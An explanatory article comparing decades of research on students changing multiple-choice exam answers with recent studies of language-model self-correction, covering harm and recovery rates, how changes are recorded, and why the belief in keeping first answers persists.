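# When Re-checking Hurts: Exam Answer-Changing Research and Self-Correction in Language Models

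## Changing an answer, in an exam and in a language model

Answer changing means going back to a question and replacing one's answer with another. Educational researchers have studied it in multiple-choice exams since the 1920s, mostly to find out whether examinees gain or lose marks by it. In the 2020s, computer scientists took up a similar question about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can answer a question, take that answer as input, and write a new one, a process usually called self-correction.

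Changing answers tends to help students in exams, but it often lowers the accuracy of language models. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues had coders examine the midterm papers of 1,561 psychology students at the University of Illinois. Of the 3,291 changed answers they found, 51% went from wrong to right and only 25% from right to wrong. Most exam studies show the same pattern, yet most people believe they should avoid changing answers, as *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (Kruger, Wirtz and Miller, 2005) points out. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 freely downloadable models answer questions and then revise every answer. Accuracy fell for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, but for only 10 of 28 on school arithmetic. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues,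 2026) reports gains on most of the tasks tested.

Rechecking an answer and perhaps changing it usually raises scores in exams but often lowers them in language model experiments. The two fields' counts of changes are less alike than they look, so it helps to know what counts as a change in each field before asking why the results differ.

### Outcomes and rates

The first answer is the one given initially, and the final answer is the one that stands after any chance to revise. Each is right or wrong. If the answer stays the same, the result is a right answer kept or a wrong answer kept. If it changes, there are three possibilities: a wrong-to-right change, a right-to-wrong change, or a wrong-to-wrong change, in which one mistake replaces another. Three rates summarize these outcomes:

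- Revision rate: changed answers as a share of all answers.
- Harm rate: right-to-wrong changes as a share of all answers that were right at first.
- Recovery rate: wrong-to-right changes as a share of all answers that were wrong at first.

Take an invented exam of 100 questions. A student gets 70 right at first, then goes back and changes 10 answers.

| First answer | What happened | Number |
|---|---|---|
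| Right | Kept | 68 |
| Right | Changed to wrong | 2 |
| Wrong | Changed to right | 5 |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong answer | 3 |
| Wrong | Kept | 22 |

The final score is 68 + 5 = 73. The revision rate is 10/100, or 10%. The harm rate is 2/70, a little under 3%, and the recovery rate is 5/30, about 17%. The three wrong-to-wrong changes raise the revision rate but do not change the score.

An exam researcher would normally report that half of this student's changes were from wrong to right and a fifth were from right to wrong. Those are fractions of the 10 changed answers, whereas the harm and recovery rates are based on the 70 answers that were right at first and the 30 that were wrong. Converting between the two requires the score before any changes, which many exam studies leave out.

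*Psychometric changes on item difficulty due to item review by examinees* (Papanastasiou, 2015) reports that students on one 64-question midterm averaged 52.3% before changing any answers. They changed 1.30% of the questions from right to wrong and 3.22% from wrong to right. They therefore lost about 2.5% of their right answers (the harm rate) and fixed about 7% of their wrong ones (the recovery rate). In Zhang's study, both rates were higher for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on the arithmetic problems of a benchmark called GSM8K. It lost 44 of its 230 right answers, a harm rate of 19.1%, and fixed 381 of its 1,089 wrong ones, a recovery rate of 35%. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because it had so few right answers to lose. The net result therefore also depends on how good the first answers were.

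Published tables do not always separate all five outcomes. Zhang, and Stav and colleagues, both combine wrong answers that were kept with wrong-to-wrong changes, so a reader can calculate harm and recovery from their counts but not the revision rate. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) counts wrong-to-wrong changes separately but combines right and wrong answers that were kept under "no change".

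### How exam researchers record a change

For most of the field's history, researchers identified changed answers from marks on paper. The Learning Scientists' *To Revise Your First Answer On A Multiple-Choice Test, Or Not* describes a typical study, in which Merry and colleagues searched 157 physiology and biology exams for eraser marks and scratch-outs and sorted them into the three kinds of change. Other researchers took steps to keep the first answer legible. Papanastasiou had students circle their answers in pen, but some students also crossed out options just to eliminate them, and those marks had to be excluded. Bauer, Kopp and Fischer (2007), in *Answer changing in multiple choice assessment change that answer when in doubt*, told students to write each change on the question paper, for instance as an arrow from A to C. Even so, 39 changes, or 10.8% of the changed items, were too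 unclear to use.

Optical scanners can do this sorting for very large exams, since they detect both the erased mark and the new one. Kim (2019), in *Partial Identification of Answer Reviewing Effects in Multiple-Choice Exams*, used scanned answers from 71,902 fourth-graders and described two things that an answer sheet doesn't show. First, it doesn't show every change when a pupil changes an answer more than once. If a pupil marks A, switches to B and then goes back to A, the sheet shows an erased B and a final A, so the researcher takes B for the first answer. This is probably a small problem, since Kim cites a 1929 count in which such cases made up 2.5% of changes. Second, and more importantly, when the first and final answers are the same, the sheet doesn't show whether the pupil looked at the question again and kept the answer or never went back to it.

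Computer-based exams close much of that gap. Gerard Kugel, who studied answer changing among dental students, told Tufts Now (*What's Best for Multiple Choice Exams?*) that a lack of real answer-tracking data had held back earlier work. Ouyang, Harik and colleagues had such data for 27,830 people sitting an American medical licensing exam, including every visit to every question and the time spent on it (*Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination*, 2019). In the one-hour block they analysed most closely, examinees returned to 36% of the questions on average and changed their answers to 3.2%, and only the changes would have shown on paper.

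Researchers who use logs must still decide which changes to count. Ouyang and colleagues ignored any change that an examinee made before moving on to another question, to exclude slips of the mouse. They also kept a small category of right-to-right changes, for examinees who left a right answer on one visit and came back to it on a later one. In *Examining Preservice Elementary Teachers' Answer Changing Behavior*, Castellano, Mikeska and colleagues (2022) gave 822 trainee teachers a science test that did not allow them to return to earlier questions, so every change they counted was of the kind Ouyang and colleagues had excluded. The trainees changed 19% of their answers. That is six times the medical figure, but because the two studies counted different changes, the gap is weak evidence that teachers are more willing than doctors to change their minds. Castellano and colleagues cite a review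 of 56 earlier studies in which the revision rate ranged from about 2% to 10%.

### How model researchers record a change

Researchers studying a model can save its first answer directly instead of looking for erasures. They send the question, save the answer, and then send a second prompt containing the question, that answer and an instruction to review it. By default, Zhang asks the model for a quick double-check and adds, "Don't change the answer unless contradicted by the question." Some experimenters add a step in which the model criticizes its answer before the final review. Huang and colleagues asked the model to criticize its answer and then answer again using the criticism, and they repeated the cycle up to twice. Stav and colleagues left out the criticism step for logic puzzles and word games but included it for harder reasoning questions.

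Both answers are recorded, so they can be compared for every question. A program usually extracts the answers from the text, which can introduce errors. In the records Zhang checked, a response with no readable answer counted as wrong. A right first answer followed by a garbled second response was therefore recorded as a right-to-wrong change, regardless of what the model had worked out in between.

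The rule for accepting a revision also affects measured accuracy. In some of Zhang's arithmetic runs, the model had to state whether it was keeping or changing its answer, and the first answer stood by default. Under that rule, Olmo-3.1-32B's accuracy rose from 47.5% to 48.6%. When Zhang ignored the rule and scored the answers in the same second responses directly, accuracy was 26.8%. Much of that gap probably reflects formatting rather than reasoning, and Zhang warns against treating it as evidence of failed self-correction.

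Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they reply, often reach an answer partway through and keep checking it without being asked. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a second model to find each candidate answer in the working. Human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of these extractions. They then compared each candidate with the next, using the same five outcomes as in the table above. Across eight models and five sets of mathematics problems, more than 90% of these further checks ended with the same answer as before, and mostly under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. This unprompted checking is the closest thing in the model research to an examinee rereading a question before moving on. It looks much more like the exam record, at least in how rarely the answer changes.

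### Revision with and without new information

Huang and colleagues use the term intrinsic self-correction for cases where a model revises its answer using only its own abilities, without new evidence, tool results or hints about whether the answer was right. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the alternatives, in which a model can run its code and see an error message, look facts up on the web, or take comments from a person or a stronger model. Because the second answer then draws on information the first lacked, an improvement shows that the model can use feedback, which is a different skill from spotting its own mistakes.

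Some early experiments gave the model the strongest hint by using an oracle label, meaning the true answer, to decide which responses it should revise. Revision stopped once an answer was right, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one and the harm rate was zero by design. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. It scored 75.8% with its first answers and 89.7% after revising with the oracle label. Without the label, one round of review lowered the score to 38.1%. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but using the oracle label this way guarantees a zero harm rate for any model. Kamoi and colleagues class such set-ups as unrealistic, since anyone who already has the right answers doesn't need to ask the model.

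Exams fall between the two cases. An examinee has no answer key, but a later question may contain a clue to an earlier one. Papanastasiou lists such clues among the known reasons for changing an answer, along with rereading the question and catching careless mistakes. A model in an intrinsic experiment reviews each question by itself, so it can't get clues from later ones.

### Chosen and imposed review

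An examinee decides which questions to revisit and then whether to change each answer. Kim insists on keeping these two decisions separate. An exam board can permit or forbid review, but it could not sensibly order candidates to change their answers. Early computer-adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the answers so far, often forbade review. Examinees on the licensing exam were selective even after going back to a question, keeping their answers on an average of 14.6 of the 16 questions they revisited in the block.

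In the standard experiment on language models, the researcher decides which answers to revisit and gives every question a second pass, including those the model answered correctly and would have had no reason to reopen. If the researcher also accepts whatever answer comes back, this is unconditional revision. The model can still keep its first answer, and how often it does varies widely. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the arithmetic problems that Huang and colleagues gave it. Claude Haiku 4.5, playing the word-association game Codenames for Stav and colleagues, replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

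This difference alone could explain much of the contrast between exams and models. Students reopen the answers they have some reason to doubt, and those are presumably wrong more often than the rest. A selection effect may therefore distort any comparison between answers that students chose to change and answers that a model had to reconsider, because the answers students changed are not a representative sample of all their answers.

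### Automatic re-checking

A student who changes an answer knows there were two, but someone using a language model may see only the second. Zhang argues that the harm rate matters whenever a system starts a revision automatically and no user checks both outputs. If the review turns a right answer into a wrong one, the user gets the wrong answer with no sign that there was a better one, and has also paid for the extra computation.

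Automatic checks are now common in work with AI agents. Anthropic's *best practices* for its programming tool Claude Code describes several meant to let a job finish correctly unattended. A separate evaluator can re-check the work after every turn. A script can stop the agent from finishing until a test passes, though the software lets the agent stop after eight blocked attempts in a row. A fresh copy of a model can try to refute the result, so that the agent that did the work does not also grade it. The script adds outside information, but the fresh copy is a second reader that may add no new facts.

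Anthropic also warns against too much checking. Its *Prompting best practices* lists over-verification and self-correction among the ways Claude Opus 5 differs from earlier Opus models and may need different instructions. For an older model that tends to overthink, the guide gives a sample instruction: "Avoid revisiting decisions unless you encounter new information that directly contradicts your reasoning." Students have been getting similar advice for decades. Wirtz and colleagues quote a Barron's guide that urges "great caution" before changing an answer on the GRE, the American graduate admissions test.

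## The case for changing exam answers

Most researchers who have counted changed answers think such warnings go too far. In *Your First Instinct May Not Always Be Correct on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2015), a press release from ETS, which runs the GRE, researcher Lydia Liu says the evidence supports changing an answer "when there is a good reason for doing so". On this view, an examinee who notices they misread a word, or remembers a relevant fact twenty questions later, should act on it.

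Their main evidence is that wrong-to-right changes outnumber right-to-wrong ones in almost every count published since the 1920s.

### From Lehman to Waddell and Blankenship

In 1928 Lehman asked whether students benefit from changing a decision in a true-false test. A true-false question has only one other answer, so every change either gains the mark or loses it. Procop, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology program directors beliefs on changing answers and literature review*, list Lehman among the many researchers who found that students usually gain from changing answers.

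Mathews followed in 1929 with a paper on "erroneous first impressions" in objective tests. According to Ouyang and colleagues, 86% of the students Mathews asked believed that changing answers would not help them, yet changes raised scores 53% of the time. That 53% is probably a share of changes rather than of students, because Ouyang and colleagues describe the 51% from the Illinois midterms in the same way, and that figure is the share of changes that went from wrong to right. *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* attributes part of students' pessimism to regret, which is sharper after changing a right answer than after keeping a wrong one.

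By 1984 Benjamin, Cavell and Shallenberger had reviewed 33 studies of answer changing. According to *Multiple-Choice Tests*, a psychology blog post that summarizes their findings, changing answers did not lower people's scores in any of them. If changing answers made no difference and each study was as likely to show a loss as a gain, the odds against 33 studies without a loss would be more than eight billion to one, so luck can't explain the results. A bias common to all the studies could explain them, since researchers generally counted changes that students chose to make.

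The individual studies were often small. Procop and colleagues describe one by Johnson in which 71 students raised their scores by changing answers and 31 lowered theirs. Another 35 either changed nothing or made equal numbers of good and bad changes. In a study by Best, gains outnumbered losses by 1,031 to 348, about three to one.

In 1994 Waddell and Blankenship pooled the published results in a meta-analysis. According to Procop and colleagues, it covered 75 studies, in which 57% of changes were from wrong to right and 21% from right to wrong. The remaining 22% must have been from one wrong answer to another. Examinees therefore gained a net 36 marks for every 100 changes. The results from the Illinois midterms were a little less favorable.

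According to Ouyang and colleagues, only one published study has argued that changing answers lowers scores. In that study, published in 2011, van der Linden, Jeon and Ferrara objected that simple counts ignore examinees' ability. They used statistical models that estimate each person's ability along with the difficulty of each question. Kim recounts that they reported "substantial losses" at every level of ability. They later acknowledged an error in their analysis. Bridgeman reanalysed the data and found that 76% of examinees had improved their scores by changing answers. Ouyang and colleagues describe the original result as retracted. Kim more cautiously calls the matter inconclusive, which seems fair, because an error in one analysis doesn't prove that ability can be ignored.

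### The GRE

Most of the early evidence came from classroom tests, where little is at stake. People taking graduate admissions or medical licensing exams prepare much more, and professional test developers write the questions. Either difference could change the result.

The GRE has let candidates go back and change answers since 2011. Liu, Bridgeman and colleagues (2015), in *Investigation of Response Changes in the GRE Revised General Test*, studied how test-takers used this option. Sparks (2015), in *Research Report*, summarizes their main results from more than 17,000 verbal and quantitative sections from 12 countries. Among candidates who changed answers, 83% improved their quantitative score and 68% their verbal score.

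An earlier ETS announcement, *Your First Instinct May Not Always Be Correct on Multiple-choice Questions* (2013), gives different figures. It describes more than 8,000 test takers from 37 countries, of whom 71.7% gained on quantitative questions and 77.1% on verbal ones. The sample sizes roughly agree if each person took one section of each kind, but the numbers of countries differ, and the verbal result is the better of the two in 2013 but the worse in 2015. The 2015 figures deserve more weight because they come from the published study. In both sets of figures, a clear majority of those who changed answers gained.

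That majority probably overstates the benefit of replacing one answer with another, because the 2013 analysis also counted questions that candidates had skipped and filled in later. A blank earns no points, so filling it in can only help. ETS reported in 2015 that every candidate who completed a skipped question ended with the same score or a better one. Blanks also affect the figure for how many candidates changed answers. ETS says that more than 95% changed at least one, whereas Sparks describes the same 95% as having changed an answer or skipped a question and returned to it.

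ETS also had a commercial reason to publicize these results. Both press releases promote the freedom to go back to earlier questions as something no rival admissions test offered.

### The medical licensing exam

Ouyang and colleagues avoided the problem with blanks by counting a change only where the examinee had already chosen an answer. They studied everyone who took Step 2 Clinical Knowledge, the second part of the USMLE licensing series, in the year starting August 2015. Nearly 90% were taking it for the first time.

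The exam had eight one-hour blocks of 40 to 45 questions. Examinees could return to questions within a block until they finished it. Ouyang and colleagues analysed block four as typical of the day, and then block eight in case tired examinees behaved differently.

In block four, 99% of examinees went back to at least one question and 68% changed at least one answer. The table gives averages per examinee, for everyone and for three groups based on total exam score. The low group is meant to contain the examinees who failed, but it has 2,508 members, while the sample description lists 3,711 failures. The medium group passed by no more than one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), and the high group passed by more than that.

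| Block four, average per examinee | All | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examinees | 27,830 | 13,405 | 11,917 | 2,508 |
| Questions revisited | 16.0 | 17.9 | 14.6 | 12.1 |
| Answers changed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Wrong-to-right | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Right-to-wrong | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Wrong-to-wrong | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Wrong-to-right changes for each right-to-wrong | 1.48 | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.28 |

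Of the 18,936 examinees who changed an answer, 44.7% raised their score for the block, 27.8% lowered it, and 27.5% kept the same score. In block eight, 45.6% raised their score and 26.8% lowered it, so a long day of testing doesn't seem to make people's changes worse.

Changing answers helped on balance here too, but by a smaller margin than in the older research. About 42% of the changes were wrong-to-right and 29% were right-to-wrong, a ratio of roughly three to two, compared with nearly three to one in Waddell and Blankenship's meta-analysis.

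Part of the gap may come from how researchers record changes. Kim points out that on paper, a student who marks the wrong bubble by accident and fixes it at once leaves the same marks as one who returns later to reconsider. Those immediate fixes are presumably almost all wrong-to-right. The paper studies count them, but Ouyang and colleagues left them out. If so, the licensing exam gives a better idea of how much reconsidering an answer helps, because the older figures also include gains from correcting slips.

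### Few changes and small gains

These examinees changed only 3.2% of their answers, or about one in 31, so "change your answer" is a poor summary of what they did. Classroom revision rates are a little higher but still low. The German medical students in *Answer changing in multiple choice assessment change that answer when in doubt* changed 5.2% of their answers. The students in a 2026 experiment in *Beyond the Bubble* changed 5.5%, for an average gain of 1.79% of the available marks.

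The average gain on the licensing exam was smaller still, at 0.19 marks per block. Examinees gained an average of 0.59 marks per block from wrong-to-right changes and lost 0.40 from right-to-wrong ones. On a block of about 44 questions, the net gain was roughly 0.4 of a percentage point. If it was the same in all eight blocks, changing answers added about 1.5 marks out of roughly 350.

Few examinees were close to that average. In block four, those who gained from changing answers gained about 1.4 marks, and those who lost marks lost about 1.2. Half of all examinees would have had the same block score without any changes, because they either made none or made changes that cancelled out.

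The German students did better. Of the 79 who took the 78-question exam, 72 changed at least one answer, and those 72 gained an average of 1.4 marks. Individual results ranged from a loss of two marks to a gain of eight, though a gain that large was unusual.

Ouyang and colleagues say the effect is modest and makes no important difference to most examinees' scores. But a mark or two could decide the result for someone close to the pass mark.

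Whether the small gain weakens the case for changing answers depends on why people make so few changes. Examinees have been told for years to be careful. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that this advice may have led them to change an answer only when they were fairly sure, and that the good results may depend on that caution. If so, encouraging people to change more answers would add changes that are worse than the ones they already make. Or examinees may be too timid and lose marks as a result. They kept most of the answers they went back to, and we can't tell from these counts how many of those they should have changed.

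The data therefore support dropping the warning more than they support encouraging students to change answers. A student who never changed an answer would miss a small average gain for no benefit. Procop and colleagues go further and call a blanket warning "likely harmful", because students who believe it may keep an answer even when they think another one is right.

### Whether stronger examinees gain more

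On the licensing exam, the high group gained slightly more from changing answers than the low group did. It changed no more answers, but it made 0.63 wrong-to-right changes per block, against 0.51 for the low group. Both groups made 0.40 right-to-wrong changes per block. The low group's other changes were mostly from one wrong answer to another, which suggests that its members often knew something was wrong but couldn't find the right option.

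To check the pattern, Ouyang and colleagues compared the odds that a change would be wrong-to-right rather than right-to-wrong, adjusting for how long the examinee spent on it. Relative to the low group, the odds were 1.25 times as high in the high group and 1.11 times as high in the medium group. The high group gained a net 0.23 marks per block and the low group 0.11, a difference of only about one mark over the whole exam.

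However, the counts in Ouyang and colleagues' table understate the difference in skill. Strong examinees had fewer wrong answers to fix but still fixed more, so their recovery rate must have exceeded the low group's by more than the gap between 0.63 and 0.51 suggests. All three groups changed about the same number of right answers to wrong ones, but the low group had fewer right answers to begin with, so its harm rate was higher.

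Sparks reports that on the GRE, too, candidates who performed better overall benefited more from the chance to reconsider. ETS adds that candidates of all abilities gained. On the licensing exam, even the lowest-scoring group also gained on average.

Researchers disagree more about how many answers strong students change. Procop and colleagues note that some researchers have found that better students change fewer answers, while others have found no significant difference. Crabtree and colleagues (2024) studied a first-year medical anatomy course and found that the best students made the fewest changes. When these students did change an answer, they usually changed it once, from wrong to right. The weakest students made the most changes, often changed the same answer repeatedly, and more often ended with a wrong answer. On the licensing exam, however, all three groups changed 1.4 answers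 per block.

Differences in available time may explain why these findings seem to conflict. A strong student has fewer wrong answers to correct, which should mean fewer changes, but may also finish early and have more time to look for mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that weaker examinees revisited fewer questions because they needed more of the hour to finish the block. In a course exam with plenty of time, weaker students would have more chance to keep changing answers.

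Best's results suggest that ability also affects which questions produce the gains. Students in the top and middle thirds of the class tended to make more of their wrong-to-right changes on hard questions, while those in the bottom third made more of theirs on easy ones. A weak student may therefore do better to use spare time reviewing questions that seemed manageable the first time. Procop and colleagues cite other work in which examinees gained little from reviewing material above their level.

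Researchers often rank students by their final score, which already includes any marks gained by changing answers. On a small class exam, a student who gains eight marks on review may move into the top group because of them. This hardly matters on the licensing exam, which had 350 questions and an average gain of one and a half marks. The licensing exam therefore provides firmer evidence that stronger examinees gain more, though the effect is small.

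### How long examinees spend on a change

Ouyang and colleagues also measured how long examinees spent on return visits to the questions they changed. After adjusting for ability and difficulty, they estimated the following averages:

- Wrong-to-right: 44.0 seconds
- Right-to-wrong: 46.4 seconds
- Wrong-to-wrong: 50.4 seconds
- Right-to-right: 58.2 seconds

Examinees spent longest on the changes that didn't affect their score, which were switches from one wrong answer to another and switches away from a right answer and back. The time spent on the second kind may mean little, since leaving a right answer and returning to it takes at least one more step than the other changes. The time spent on wrong-to-wrong changes is easier to explain, because people who don't know the answer tend to reread the question for hints.

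Good changes were only 2.4 seconds faster than bad ones. The difference is statistically significant, but with nearly 40,000 changes in the block, even a tiny difference would be. An examinee could not use the difference to decide whether to trust a change.

Crabtree and colleagues found a far bigger gap. In their anatomy course, students spent an average of 45 seconds on a single wrong-to-right change and just over two minutes on a single right-to-wrong one. Procop and colleagues conclude from this that a student who quickly becomes confident that an answer is wrong should change it. The licensing exam results give that rule little support. However, the two studies may have timed different things. Crabtree and colleagues also report 51 seconds for answers that students never changed, so they were probably timing all the work on a question, whereas Ouyang and colleagues timed only the return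 visits.

Studies agree more about changing the same answer more than once. Among the German students, 19 did this, and on average 78% of their second or later changes were from one wrong answer to another. They gained about a tenth of a mark each. Ouyang and colleagues cite a similar result from 36 candidates on a German national medical exam, whose scores improved when they changed an answer once but not when they kept changing it. Both groups were small, but the result makes sense because someone on a third answer to the same question has probably run out of reasons and started guessing.

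## The case for keeping the first answer

People who advise students to keep their first answers think that even a single change is often a guess. They believe a first response draws on what the student has learned, and that worry can later interfere with that knowledge. A student who can't give a definite reason for a change knows no more than before, so the new answer is unlikely to be better.

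In *Should Students Change Answers?*, an episode of the anatomy and physiology teaching podcast TAPP Radio, Krista Rompolski explains how a student can be right without feeling sure. Students who have studied the material may recognize the right option, but if they have never practiced recalling it from memory, they may not know why it is right. That uncertainty may lead them to switch to a wrong answer. Rompolski tells students to change an answer only when they strongly recall a new piece of information.

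Jain, Patel and colleagues (2024) give medical students similar advice in *A Strategic Approach to Succeed on Clinical Case-Based Multiple-Choice Exams*. Their advice is based on dual process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Students should cover the options, think of an answer and then look for it in the list. If it is there, it is probably right, and they should only skim the other options for errors, because dwelling on them can lead students to talk themselves into a wrong one. When they return to a question later, often in a hurry, they should change the answer only if they find "conclusive evidence from the case" for a different one. Jain and colleagues think anxious students are especially likely to second-guess themselves.

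### When a change is a guess

The point about guessing is correct. Suppose a question has five options and the student's first answer has a 40% chance of being right. The other four options share the remaining 60%, so a student who switches to one of them at random has only a 15% chance of being right. More generally, if there are *k* options and the first answer is right with probability *p*, a random switch is right with probability (1 − *p*)/(*k* − 1). This is lower than *p* whenever *p* is above 1/*k*, meaning whenever the first answer was better than a random pick.

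The changes that students make don't look random. *Answer changing in multiple choice assessment change that answer when in doubt* reports that 48% of German medical students' first changes were wrong-to-right, 22% were right-to-wrong and 30% were wrong-to-wrong. Students who changed a wrong answer therefore found the right one about 60% of the time. Most of the questions had five options, and on those a random switch from a wrong answer would find the right one a quarter of the time. If the students had all been guessing between two plausible options, wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong changes would have been about equally common. Some of the changes may have been guesses, but the students as a group clearly knew something that helped them.

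Researchers disagree about how good a reason a student needs to change an answer. Merry and colleagues, whose study the podcast discusses, advise students to change an answer if they think it is wrong and another is right. Jain and colleagues require conclusive evidence, a much stricter standard. On an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, the best choice is the option most likely to be right. A student who gives a new option a 60% chance and the old one 30% should switch, even though the evidence is far from conclusive.

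A stricter rule would make sense if students under stress tend to overrate the new option. Jain and colleagues worry about this, but say they lacked empirical data and built their approach on theory. They also suggest that students go through their practice tests and count how often they changed answers in each direction. That would be useful if some people were reliably good or bad at changing answers, but Merry and colleagues compared students' results on two exams and found no evidence of such people. A student who changes two or three answers per test would also need many tests to see a pattern.

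Some people who reject the traditional advice still keep part of it. LSU Health's *Tips on Changing Answers on High-Stakes Medical Exams* calls the belief that first answers are best a myth, but it tells students to keep an answer if they feel only "vague doubt" or would be guessing again. It tells them to change an answer if they have remembered a key fact, noticed that they misread the question or found a flaw in their reasoning.

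In *Preparing Midwifery Students for the Certification Examination by Debunking Prevalent Test‐Taking Myths*, Faucett (2025) objects to the idea that students can rely on their first response. Students with anxiety or a history of trauma often don't trust their instincts, so telling them to go with their gut doesn't help. Faucett also thinks students who decide on an answer before reading the options will look for evidence that confirms it, and recommends that they read the options first and try to explain why the others are wrong before choosing one.

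Faucett does agree with Jain and colleagues that agonizing over a change makes students more anxious without helping them solve the problem. The suggested remedy for anxious students is to flag a difficult question, leave it blank and commit to an answer at the end. That way they have no first answer to reconsider, though they risk running out of time. Both articles draw their methods from coaching experience and general psychology, and neither tests them in an experiment.

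### How common the belief is

The belief that changing answers lowers scores used to be very common. According to Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues, research shows that about three in four students hold it. They also cite a Texas A&M University faculty survey in which 55% expected changes to lower scores and 16% expected them to raise scores. Both findings seem to come from Benjamin, Cavell and Shallenberger's 1984 review, so they describe an earlier generation. *Identification of parameters for electronic distance examinations* suggests that the belief may help explain why veterinary students changed so few of their answers on five exams.

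Merry and colleagues found less support for keeping the first answer in a 2021 study that surveyed faculty and students at Saint Francis University in Pennsylvania. According to TAPP Radio, about 36% of the 97 faculty members who replied thought that changes usually hurt students' grades. Of the 318 students who replied, 51% thought that changes helped and only about a quarter thought they hurt. The student figures are less reliable because only 14% of the roughly 2,300 students surveyed replied, compared with about three-quarters of the full-time faculty.

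The podcast's host, Kevin Patton, suspects that students now learn better test-taking strategies in workshops that their teachers don't attend. His web page on test-taking used to tell students not to change answers. Another instructor wrote to him that the research contradicted this advice, and Patton checked and removed it.

In early 2025, Procop and colleagues asked the directors of American pathology residency programs about the saying that changing an answer is more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse. Of the 142 directors, 87 replied. Of those 87, 80 had heard the saying or something like it, and 58 had received the advice from a mentor. Only 22 believed it, while 23 did not and 42 didn't know.

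Fifteen directors, or 17%, had given their own residents this advice. Six said it is best to trust one's instincts, especially when unsure. Five said nervous people overthink questions, and four cited personal experience. The first reason is the weakest, because a resident's first answer is more likely to be wrong when the resident is unsure. Low certainty is a reason to keep that answer only if the resident has no better alternative.

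The other 72 directors had not given the advice, and 59 of them explained why. The most common reason, given by 18, was that it depends on the situation. They thought a resident who later remembers something important should probably change the answer, but one who is still unsure should not. LSU Health gives its students similar advice. Another 16 directors thought the saying about keeping the first answer was wrong or weren't sure about it, and 12 had never seen data to support it.

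Faucett says that educators and social media routinely tell students not to change answers. According to Tufts Now, Gerard Kugel became interested in the subject after hearing a colleague tell a class, "Remember, your first answer is usually the correct one." That is true on any exam where students get more than half the questions right at first, but that doesn't mean a first answer is usually right once the student doubts it.

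### Regret and memory

*Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* links the regret people feel after a bad answer change to how easily they remember it. Someone who changes a right answer to a wrong one can easily imagine having left it alone, so that mistake is easier to remember than one made by keeping a wrong answer. People therefore believe that changes go wrong more often than they do. Kruger, Wirtz and Miller tested this explanation in four studies.

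Erasures on the Illinois midterms showed that students changed wrong answers to right ones twice as often as right answers to wrong ones. But the students thought that a change would most likely lead to a wrong answer, and that changing answers would hurt test takers overall. They also thought that someone torn between two answers should expect the first to be right.

A student would have had trouble noticing that changing answers helped on average. The Illinois students made an average of two changes each and gained about half a mark. If each change has a 25% chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one, and changes are independent, a student who makes two changes has a 44% chance of losing at least one right answer. Many students who gain from changing answers over several exams will therefore have some bad changes to remember.

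In the second study, undergraduates imagined taking a very important multiple-choice exam. They considered two mistakes: switching from a right answer to a wrong one, and sticking with a wrong answer when their second guess was right. By a wide margin, they judged the switch to be more regrettable, more foolish and easier to avoid. Both mistakes lose the same number of marks, so the marks can't explain the difference. But because the exam was imaginary, the study measured how people expect to feel, which may differ from how they feel after a real exam.

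In the third study, participants spent 30 minutes on difficult, real questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, or the GRE. If they were unsure, they could select two options and then say which had been their first instinct. Erasures don't show this, because they leave no trace of an alternative that a student considered and rejected. Participants were more likely to be wrong when they stuck with their first instinct than when they switched. Yet they later remembered sticking as having worked relatively well and switching as having worked relatively badly.

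The last study used a mock game show modeled on *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* Some participants watched a contestant who repeatedly stuck with a first instinct, and others watched one who repeatedly switched. Both contestants got the same number of answers right and wrong. Participants found the switching contestant more frustrating to watch, remembered the sticking strategy as more helpful and rated it more favorably. Those who were more frustrated tended to remember the contestant's strategy as more harmful, and those who remembered it as more harmful tended to rate it lower.

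This last study is the best evidence for the proposed explanation, because the two strategies produced equal results and only the way the contestant reached them differed. The later steps are less certain, because the researchers controlled which strategy people watched but not how frustrated they felt or what they remembered. People who already disliked switching could have been more frustrated by it and also remembered it as worse. The ratings also measured what participants thought of someone else's strategy, not whether they changed fewer answers on their own next exam.

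### Other reasons the belief may last

Regret is probably only part of the explanation. Two-thirds of the pathology directors had received the advice from a mentor, and only four of the 15 who passed it on cited personal experience. People can evidently pick up the belief without ever having lost marks by changing an answer. Regret may still make the advice more convincing when they hear it, or may have influenced the mentor who taught it.

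The way teachers review exams may also give students a distorted picture of answer changes. Faucett points out that reviews usually cover only the questions a student got wrong, so they include right-to-wrong changes but leave out wrong-to-right ones. Even a student with a perfect memory would see mostly the bad changes. Faucett recommends going through every question, and Rompolski also suggests showing students the changes that helped them.

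Faucett describes a student who gets 31 right on a 40-question test with a pass mark of 32, and who blames the result on two answers they changed from right to wrong. Faucett says the student is overlooking the other seven questions they missed. That is fair, but the student would have scored 33 and passed if they had left those two answers alone. The student is wrong, though, to conclude that they should never change an answer, because other changes on the same test or an earlier one may have gained them marks.

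The Saint Francis survey also suggests that people can overcome the effect of regret. If the survey is roughly representative of the students there, about half of them believed that changing answers helps, although they presumably regret bad changes as much as anyone. Wirtz and colleagues don't recommend that people always second-guess themselves, and they leave open whether habitually doubting themselves would help people do better. Their studies therefore don't settle whether anxious students should be more cautious than others.

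### A statistical challenge and its retraction

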